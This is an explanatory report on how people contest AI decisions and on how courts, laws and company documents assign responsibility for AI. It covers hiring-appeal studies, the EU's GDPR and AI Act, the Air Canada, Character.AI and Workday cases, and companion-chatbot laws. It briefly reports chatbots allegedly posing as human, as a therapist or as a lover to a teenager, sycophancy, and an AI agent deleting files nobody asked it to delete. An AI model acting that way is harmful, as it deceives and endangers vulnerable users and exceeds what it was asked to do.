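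People may also reject an answer because they didn't read it properly, or because they distrust all AI. Reliance isn't a meaningful measure for a rejected job applicant, who can't give the decision less weight because the employer has already acted on it.

Few studies seem to measure directly whether people subject to AI decisions contest them. Wang and colleagues write that earlier research on applicants and others like them mostly measured how fair they thought a decision was. Fairness ratings are only indirect evidence, since someone may think a decision unfair but not appeal because it would take months, or think the process was fair but appeal because the software got a date wrong.

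### How much do job seekers value an appeal?

Wang and colleagues asked 1,919 American job seekers to make eight choices between pairs of imaginary hiring systems. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, how often they wrongly rejected qualified applicants, and which safeguards they offered. Accuracy and safeguards varied separately, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each. The table shows how much each feature raised a system's chance of being chosen.

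| Change to the hiring system | Increase in chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human makes the decision with AI's help, instead of AI alone | 27.2 |
| A human reviews a rejection on request | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks the system for bias | 6.8 |

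People valued having a human make the decision about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by two thirds. They valued being able to appeal more than twice as much as a bias audit, which may protect applicants as a group but doesn't give individuals a way to object.

People valued an appeal about as much when the software was less accurate, and the results were precise enough to make a change of more than 3 percentage points unlikely. If people value appeals only because appeals correct mistakes, the researchers expected them to value an appeal more when the software makes more mistakes. Suppose a human review reverses half of all wrongful rejections. Among 100 qualified applicants, it would rescue 5 if the software wrongly rejects 10, and 15 if it wrongly rejects 30, so an appeal should be worth about three times as much in the less accurate system.

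Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that applicants value an appeal partly for its own sake, perhaps because it shows them respect. They note that people may instead doubt that an appeal works in a company whose software makes many mistakes, or may infer from the offer of an appeal that the system makes fewer mistakes than stated.

A more mundane explanation may be that people comparing two lists of features counted each feature as a plus without working out how it would interact with the others. Another of the study's results fits this. Participants slightly preferred a system in which AI makes suggestions and a human decides over one in which AI first screens out some applicants. Only the first system lets a human see the applications that the AI would reject, so the preference for it should have grown as wrongful rejections became more common, but it did not.

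These choices show that people want the option to appeal, but not how many would use it. The appeals in the experiment required nothing of participants, while real ones take time and may fail. People may also continue with an application without accepting the process. About 8% of participants doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but still intended to apply to employers that used it.

Earlier studies, which Wang and colleagues summarise, suggest that the kind of human involvement matters. Applicants in a study by Lavanchy and colleagues (2023) thought fully automated hiring less fair than hiring that involved a human, even when both performed equally well. Yurrita and colleagues (2023) described an automated loan decision to participants. Adding a human supervisor did not make it seem fairer, but explanations and a way to contest it mattered to people. A supervisor may add little if people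 think the software still makes the decision. Lyons and colleagues (2022) found that rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out.

Explanations may affect perceived fairness less than their popularity suggests. In three experiments reported in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) found that the style of an explanation affected people's sense of justice mainly when they saw several styles. People who repeatedly saw the same style responded more to the details of the case. A real applicant usually receives only one explanation, so they have nothing to compare it with.

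Perceived fairness can also be misleading. Wang and colleagues cite research from 1990 in which people thought a decision fairer when they could give their opinion, even if they gave it too late to change anything. An employer could therefore make rejected applicants feel better with an appeal form that nobody reads. Researchers who measured only satisfaction would count that as a success, so they also need to record how many decisions the appeals change.

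### Designs that make people check

Cognitive forcing means designing software so that people have to think before they can accept its answer. In the simplest version, they give their own judgment before they see the AI's. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt hasty conclusions. Cognitive forcing might have helped in the film-trivia experiments, where people almost stopped saying "I don't know" once an AI could answer for them.

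Explanations can make people less likely to check an AI's output if they take a fluent explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) report that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance more than explanations did in a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, but that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

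Ghosh and colleagues tested a newer version for LLMs, which often show users a plan before or alongside the finished work. They had 214 people review plans and drafts that GPT-4o had produced for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, a second had to think through what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth answered no extra questions.

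People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed drafts least often, and people who answered what-if questions accepted them most often. The paper concludes that looking for assumptions was the most effective way to reduce overreliance. But the only statistically reliable difference in overreliance was between those two groups, so the experiment did not show that either exercise was better than no exercise.

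A second analysis further weakens the case for the assumption questions. In the raw results, people who answered them judged the drafts most accurately. But after Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and tasks, these participants' odds of judging a draft correctly were 0.45 times those of people who had no extra questions. Because the two analyses conflict, it would be unwise to build the questions into an office's software based on either one.

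Participants rated the what-if questions as more helpful, even though people who answered them accepted flawed drafts most often. As with the devil's advocates, people's ratings were a poor measure of what worked.

The extra questions did not detectably increase the mental effort people reported, but with only 45 to 60 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest increase. Extra steps also take time. Suppose the housing charity's caseworker handles 30 claims a day, the AI gets three wrong, and she notices one of those errors. If a two-minute exercise on every claim helps her notice two, she would spend an hour a day to catch one more error.

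That may be worthwhile when an error could cost a tenant 1,000. But if the AI improves to getting only one claim in a hundred wrong, the exercise would take about ten hours per extra error caught. The caseworker would also have less reason to take the exercise seriously, because it would almost never reveal a problem. Reserving it for large or unusual claims would make more sense.

Cognitive forcing, which prompts people to think before accepting an AI's output, only helps them notice errors. A caseworker who spots a bad valuation still needs permission to reject it. Cognitive forcing also does nothing directly for the tenant affected by the valuation, because she never sees the software.

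### Designing decisions that people can dispute

*Designing for Contestation* (2021) distinguishes letting expert users explore and correct a system as they work, which may improve its decisions, from giving the people subject to those decisions a way to appeal. An appeal process may not require a new interface. An employer could send a clear letter and have someone read the replies.

Under a broader idea of contestable AI, people can influence a system throughout its life. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) describes several versions of this idea. Almada includes human intervention while developers are still building the system. Sarra argues that putting a human in the loop is not enough unless that person and the people affected can respond to each other's arguments. Other researchers have combined such ideas into a framework of five system features and six development practices, but in 2023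 nobody had validated it, and it gave practitioners little guidance.

*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analysed submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics and found that most submitters treated contestation as an appeal after the decision. They wanted people to receive notice of the decision, an explanation that gave them grounds to object, and an accessible appeal process.

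An explanation can be true and still give someone no grounds to object. To be open to dispute, it has to include the facts behind the decision and the rule applied to them. If an employer tells a job applicant only that she scored 61 and needed 70, she can't tell what went wrong. If it says that it counted 11 months of relevant experience and required 24, she can point to the two years it overlooked.

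The reviewer matters as much as the reasons. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that human reviewers can defer to the recommendation they are supposed to check, or make decisions less accurate by intervening. Someone who sees the AI's score of 61 before opening the tenant's application may look for reasons to agree. The employer could ask the reviewer to judge the application before seeing the score, another use of cognitive forcing. The reviewer would also need enough time to do this and the authority to reverse the decision.

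The employer also has to keep a record of the decision, including the information the software used, the version that was running, its output, and anything a human changed. This is especially important with LLMs, because running the application through the software again may produce a different assessment. Without a record, neither the tenant nor the reviewer could find out why the first assessment went against her.

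A serious review process costs money. If an employer rejects 10,000 people and 5% appeal, spending 15 minutes on each appeal takes 125 hours, or about three weeks of one person's work. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) warns that sending so many disputes to the courts would overwhelm them. People could instead contest decisions inside the software, but that might seem less fair without human contact. Automated screening saves far more than three weeks of work, though, so the employer could reasonably spend some of the savings on appeals.

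Appeals can also miss bias that affects a whole group. If the software marks down everyone over 50, each older applicant sees only their own rejection and can't recognise the pattern. A bias audit could find it, even though job seekers valued audits least of all the safeguards. Employers need both appeals and audits, because an audit wouldn't find an individual error like the tenant's missing two years.

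### Rights to contest and to an explanation

People can contest some automated decisions under European law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

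The word "solely" is less restrictive than it sounds. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the EU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. Article 22 could therefore help the tenant if software rejected her with no human involved, and perhaps if a manager rejected her mainly because of the AI's score. It would be less likely to help if the manager had weighed her whole application and treated the score as a minor factor. From outside the company, she may find it hard to show which happened.

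The EU is considering changes to Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the European Commission's proposal would move the article away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise among member states seemed to drop that change. A later draft from May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again included amendments to the article. It kept the right not to be subject to automated decisions and the three safeguards, but allowed an organisation to automate a decision even if a human could have made it.

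EU member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations could begin once the European Parliament had settled its own position. The existing Article 22 applies until a new law takes effect.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, an online guide for organisations that use AI, the right applies when a high-risk AI system plays a role in a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The organisation that used the system must clearly explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment and education, except for safety components in critical infrastructure.

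It is less clear how much people can use Article 86 yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed three sections of rules for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is not in those sections, so it appears to apply already. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide to the amendment by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, likewise advises checking each provision's date instead of assuming that all of them were postponed.

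However, the postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk and the supplier's duty to provide instructions for use. An employer might argue that it can't yet tell whether its software is high-risk, or that it lacks the information to give a proper explanation. Someone who wants an explanation before December 2027 may have to argue about the law before learning anything about the decision.

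Article 86 can help someone rejected by a manager who used AI, but it entitles them only to an explanation, not a second decision. Article 22 lets people contest a decision, but only if the software made it or the person who made it relied heavily on the software's output. New York City's rules on hiring software, which Wang and colleagues describe, are weaker. Employers must tell applicants how to request an alternative process but do not have to provide one. An applicant there who notices a problem, feels entitled to object and knows whom to write to might still have little reason to expect a result.

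None of this shows how often people use such rights, because job seekers' preferences don't measure use and Article 86 has probably applied for only four months. Even a count of appeals would be hard to interpret. If an employer rejected 10,000 people and received 20 appeals, it might have made few mistakes, or hardly anyone might have known they could object. If 15 of the 20 appeals succeeded, that would suggest further mistakes among the other rejections, although people with the strongest cases may be the most likely to appeal. The employer could estimate how many mistakes went unchallenged by having someone review a random sample of the uncontested rejections.

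## How do laws, courts and company documents fix the frame?

No court in the cases below has held an AI itself responsible for its mistakes. Which company or person is responsible instead depends heavily on whether the judge sees the AI as a tool, a product, a form of speech or somebody's agent. Legislators have started to ban some frames, mainly for children. Companies describe the same system differently in different documents, and their contracts rarely use the friendliest description.

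### The chatbot that was supposed to answer for itself

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on the airline's website suggested Moffatt could apply for the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards, but employees later said the airline didn't allow this. Moffatt claimed the $880 difference between the fares, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability*.

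Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The small-claims tribunal in British Columbia took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. In February 2024 the tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a total of $812.02, according to Mondaq.

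The argument was weak even on its own terms. Air Canada would normally have been liable if a human employee had given Moffatt the same advice, so treating the chatbot as an agent instead of a web page should have made no difference. Air Canada could have escaped liability only if the chatbot were a legal person for whom the airline had no responsibility, and Moffatt would then have had to sue the chatbot, which had no money.

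The technology lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) traces the principle to much older cases about ordinary computers, in which courts treated a program as a tool and held its user responsible for the results. One American insurer, for example, had to honour a policy renewal that its computer had issued.

But the decision is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. The tribunal found Air Canada negligent after the airline gave no evidence about how the chatbot worked, and Sookman thinks a company that could show careful training and testing might have a defence. Air Canada also doesn't seem to have relied on any terms and conditions. According to a later article that Sookman cites, the chatbot wasn't built with AI.

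### Product or speech?

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old, died by suicide in 2024 after using chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, and Google. *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (Brittain, 2025) reports that her complaint alleged the company had programmed its chatbots to present themselves as a real person, a licensed psychotherapist and an adult lover. She thus accused the company of promoting its chatbots to a child as companions and professional advisors.

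The legal argument was about whether the chatbot was a product or speech, not about either of those roles. Garcia's side called it a defective product, according to a statement published by the Center for Humane Technology. Makers of products can be liable for unsafe designs even if they meant no harm. The defendants replied that a chatbot's output is speech, protected by the First Amendment much as a novel is. If courts agree, most claims like Garcia's will probably fail, according to an article from the think tank AEI, whose author favours that protection.

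In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. She also accepted the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in conversations. A missing age check is clearly a matter of design, but a chatbot's claim to be a therapist is harder to classify because it is made in conversation and the company's design may have made it likely. The free-speech group FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, criticises the judge's treatment of the First Amendment as cursory.

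If the settlement holds, no higher court will review the early ruling in this case, and other judges will remain free to reject it. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the lawsuit, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The agreement also covered other families' lawsuits, and the filings contained no admission of liability, Fortune (2026) reports. In February, lawyers were still arguing over fees from the pending settlement.

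### When hiring software counts as an agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through a platform made by the software company Workday. He says every employer turned him down, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers.

He could do this because American discrimination law covers "any agent" of an employer as well as the employer. Under the theory Chang explains in *Algorithm as Agent*, if an employer hands part of its hiring to another company, that company can be liable too. This makes Workday responsible along with the employers.

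In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed the theory to proceed. As Mobley described it, she wrote, the software was "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. If an employer instead used a spreadsheet to sort workers by birthdate and remove everyone over 40, she reasoned, the spreadsheet's maker would not be an agent, because the employer would have made the whole decision.

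Chang argues that whether hiring software is treated as a tool or its supplier as an agent depends on how much of the decision the employer has handed over. Suppose a recruiter receives 200 applications, the software recommends 20, and she reads only those. She formally has the final say, but the software has in effect rejected the other 180 applicants, so its supplier looks like an agent. If she reads all 200 and often disagrees with the software, it looks more like a tool. The same program could therefore be classified differently depending on how each employer uses it.

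Workday now uses that possibility in its defence. By November 2026, more than 15,000 people had joined the age discrimination part of the case. On 10 November, Workday asked the judge to break up that group and refuse a wider class action, describing itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court could only judge agency job by job. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined. It adds that applicants reported the same rejections and silences from the 112 employers that had switched on the disputed features as from the nearly 500 that had not.

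Judge Lin has scheduled a hearing for 9 March 2027. Workday failed in June to get the California law claims thrown out, and in July to get an immediate appeal on part of the age claims. But no court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

To avoid liability, Air Canada called the chatbot it used an agent, while Workday calls the software it supplies a tool. Calling software a tool puts responsibility on whoever uses it, which benefits suppliers such as Workday.

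That user may be an ordinary member of the public. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT gave a journalist a false answer about a radio host, who sued OpenAI for defamation. The journalist had realised within about an hour and a half that the answer was false, and a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025. Chang reads the case as one where the user stayed in charge, because the journalist chose the question and judged the answer. So if the tenant with the broken boiler takes bad advice from ChatGPT, she may count as the tool's user and bear the loss. If the landlord's chatbot misstates her rights, the landlord is the user, and Moffatt's case would help her.

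Lawyers can also choose a different frame. In January 2026, job applicants sued Eightfold under laws on consumer reports. Eightfold's AI recommends candidates for recruiters to review. The suit treats the software's assessment of a person like a credit report, which the person may have a right to see and dispute.

### Who should be liable when nobody intended the harm?

Some states have begun to make rules about responsibility for employers' use of AI. California's employment regulations of October 2025 define an agent to include someone who carries out an employer's traditional functions through an automated decision system. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims since 1 October 2026.

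A federal bill from September 2025, the AI LEAD Act, would class AI systems as products and let people sue developers over harm from defective designs. This would settle, in Garcia's favour, whether a chatbot is a product. It would also help people harmed by an AI agent that does something nobody asked for, such as deleting a customer's files, because they could point to an unsafe design without showing that anyone meant the agent to do it.

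Other lawmakers want to keep AI itself from becoming a defendant. Idaho and Utah passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person, in 2022 and 2024 respectively, and a bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would do the same and declare AI systems nonsentient.

A legal person doesn't need a mind. Companies are legal persons, and suing them works because they own things. In principle, an AI could carry insurance and pay damages from it. But a developer might then insure an AI for only 10,000 and release it, and people who suffered 100,000 of harm would recover a tenth of their losses. The developer could avoid paying the rest by arguing, as Air Canada did, that the AI was responsible for its own actions. The laws against AI personhood prevent this, but they don't settle which human or company should pay.

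### Laws that block a frame

Twelve American states have passed laws on companion chatbots, and some of these laws take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

New York and California differ a good deal on when companies must remind users that a chatbot is not human. In New York, companies must tell every user at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. The opening notice is required only once a day. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a notice for adults only if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human. Users the company knows are minors get a reminder every three hours that also tells them to take a break. Californians harmed by a violation can sue for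 at least $1,000 per violation. In New York, only the attorney general can act, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

In October 2026, New York's governor signed a much stricter law, which applies to children under 18 from 1 January 2027. It bans features instead of just requiring notices. The table shows some of them, drawing on the text published by the New York State Senate and a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild. (The law does not mention frames, so the second column is an interpretation.)

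| What the chatbot may not do with a child | Frame it mainly blocks |
|---|---|
| Suggest that it is human, alive or has human emotions | Companion |
| State or imply a personal relationship | Companion |
| State or imply a professional relationship | Advisor or advocate |
| State or imply that it is an authority figure | Oracle |
| Present its output as personal opinion or an emotional appeal | Companion or advisor |
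| Flatter the child | Companion |

That leaves little besides the tool frame. A child may still see the chatbot as a friend, since the law can control only what the chatbot writes. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several of the categories are broad or undefined, so it isn't clear where ordinary responsiveness ends and banned behaviour begins (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). If a 15-year-old writes that her dog has died, replying "I'm so sorry" could count as an expression of human emotion. The Business Council of New York State had objected to an earlier draft because its definition of a chatbot seemed to cover almost every generative AI product.

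California chose a different approach in September 2026. Developers must assess the risks their chatbots pose to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit. This gives companies more freedom in design, but the result depends on how well the auditors do their job.

Other rules limit AI that poses as a professional. Several of the companion laws bar companies from letting a chatbot present itself as a mental health professional, and at least eight other state laws deal only with mental health chatbots. Tobey and colleagues note that Colorado's law, which takes effect in 2027, also restricts claims to be a health care provider, dietitian or attorney.

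If such a law bans only claiming to be a professional, a chatbot can still sound like one. In the financial advice experiment described earlier, people rated advice in a planner's style more highly even when it had no label. A chatbot that writes like an attorney and cites the right statute, but never claims to be an attorney, might win almost as much trust as one that does. Banning the advice itself would prevent this, but would also take the advice away from people who can't afford an attorney. Connecticut has partly done this for minors by barring companies, with narrow exceptions, from offering them a companion chatbot that could foreseeably offer mental health services.

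### Does it help to say "this is an AI"?

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot makers since August 2026 to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. It also requires disclosure of deepfakes and of AI-generated text published to inform the public. Publishers can leave out the label on such text if a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

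Alex Bores, one of the legislators behind New York's reminders, said in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that people start to treat an AI as human even though they know they are talking to an AI. He said a reminder interrupts the process of getting attached.

There is little evidence that reminding people every three hours that they are dealing with an AI has an effect. None of the experiments covered so far tested this. In the closest experiments, on political persuasion and sycophancy, simply telling people that they were dealing with an AI made no difference, although some more specific warnings helped.

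The timing of the notices is also odd. In New York, someone who talks to a companion for two hours every evening would see one notice a day but never the three-hour reminder, even after 730 hours of conversation in a year. In California, an adult who always knew the companion was an AI might see no notice at all. These rules usefully protect people from being fooled about what they are talking to, but most people who grow attached to a companion, including the women who had built their own, already know it is an AI.

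A better trial would randomly assign regular users to no reminder, the legal reminder, or a more specific one ("this chatbot tends to agree with you"), then measure how often they follow its advice and how much they use it. It should also record distress, since a reminder that the chatbot isn't a person could hurt someone who turned to it because they had no one else to talk to.

### What companies write about their models

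OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution set out how each company wants its models to behave. The Model Spec puts OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from businesses that build on the model, then the user's. Anthropic's constitution has a similar order, but it's based on how much to trust each party and isn't a strict ranking. A landlord who builds a chatbot on either company's model therefore has more say over it than the tenant who uses it. Under Anthropic's constitution, the landlord may restrict what Claude discusses, but may not turn it against the tenant's basic interests or have it deny being an AI when she sincerely asks.

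Anthropic's January 2026 constitution calls Claude an "AI collaborator", though it says the term suggests more shared ownership of the work than Claude usually has. It asks for frank advice based on real care rather than defensive caution, and Anthropic hopes people will return to Claude as they would to a trusted person who cares about them. OpenAI's document describes a slightly more distant relationship, in which the assistant should be a firm sounding board with no agenda of its own. Since October 2025 it has also instructed the assistant to support users' ties with other people, even if those users see the assistant as a companion.

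The contracts describe AI as much closer to a tool. In its December 2024 terms of use, OpenAI tells people not to treat output as their only source of truth or "as a substitute for professional advice". The terms also limit the company's liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid over the previous 12 months. Someone who pays $20 a month and loses $1,000 by following ChatGPT's advice could recover at most $240, unless consumer law overrides the limit. In its consumer terms, Anthropic also tells people to check outputs independently before relying on them.

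OpenAI shows the clearest contrast between how a company promotes its AI and what it disclaims. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared using it to talking to a PhD-level expert in any subject. People hire experts largely so that they don't have to check everything themselves, but OpenAI uses its terms to tell users to do that checking. Similarly, Replika has advertised itself as "the AI companion who cares", while its terms state that its maker is not a healthcare provider.

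This is defensible, because a system can be as knowledgeable as an expert and still make mistakes, and users are better off with a warning. A friend who is a doctor would also tell you to see your own doctor. But patients can sue a doctor for negligent treatment, and a regulator can stop that doctor from practising. Advertising encourages chatbot users to trust the system, but under the contract they bear most of the harm if that trust is misplaced.

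Consumer protection law lets the authorities challenge this, because it can treat a misleading impression as a wrong regardless of the small print. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI under such laws in October 2026, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults. If the states win, it could become expensive for a company to promote the friendlier frame without accepting responsibility for it.

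### Does the tool frame keep people accountable?

The best argument for calling AI a tool is that software can't pay compensation, lose a licence or feel a punishment. If the law treats AI as a tool, somebody has to find the person or company behind it. This can be quick, as in Moffatt's case, where the tribunal took only a few sentences to reject the idea that the chatbot was responsible for itself.

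The objection to "tool" is that the word also suggests something that does only what its user makes it do. But an AI company decides how readily its chatbot gives a verdict, whether it agrees with an angry user, and how it reacts when someone wants to end the conversation. A user who blames herself for a badly worded question may never think of those choices. Similarly, Workday's description of itself as a vendor draws attention away from how its software scores people.

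This objection has less force against a fuller idea of a tool, because toolmakers are also responsible for defects. If a car's brakes fail, we don't question only the driver. Garcia's lawyers relied on this responsibility when they called the chatbot a product. A narrower version of the frame, in which only the software's users count, hides the developer's choices.

For the housing charity, the fuller version would mean asking who made which part of the decision. The caseworker would answer for whether she checked the valuation in the time she had, the charity for how much time it gave her, and the supplier for software that undervalues certain kinds of claim. The charity and the supplier could agree by contract how to split the cost, as Chang says Workday and its customers already do. But if the charity downloaded a free model and ran it on its own computers, Chang would hold only the charity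 liable, because the developer never agreed to act for it. The tenant's claim would be just as undervalued, and the developer's choices might still be why.
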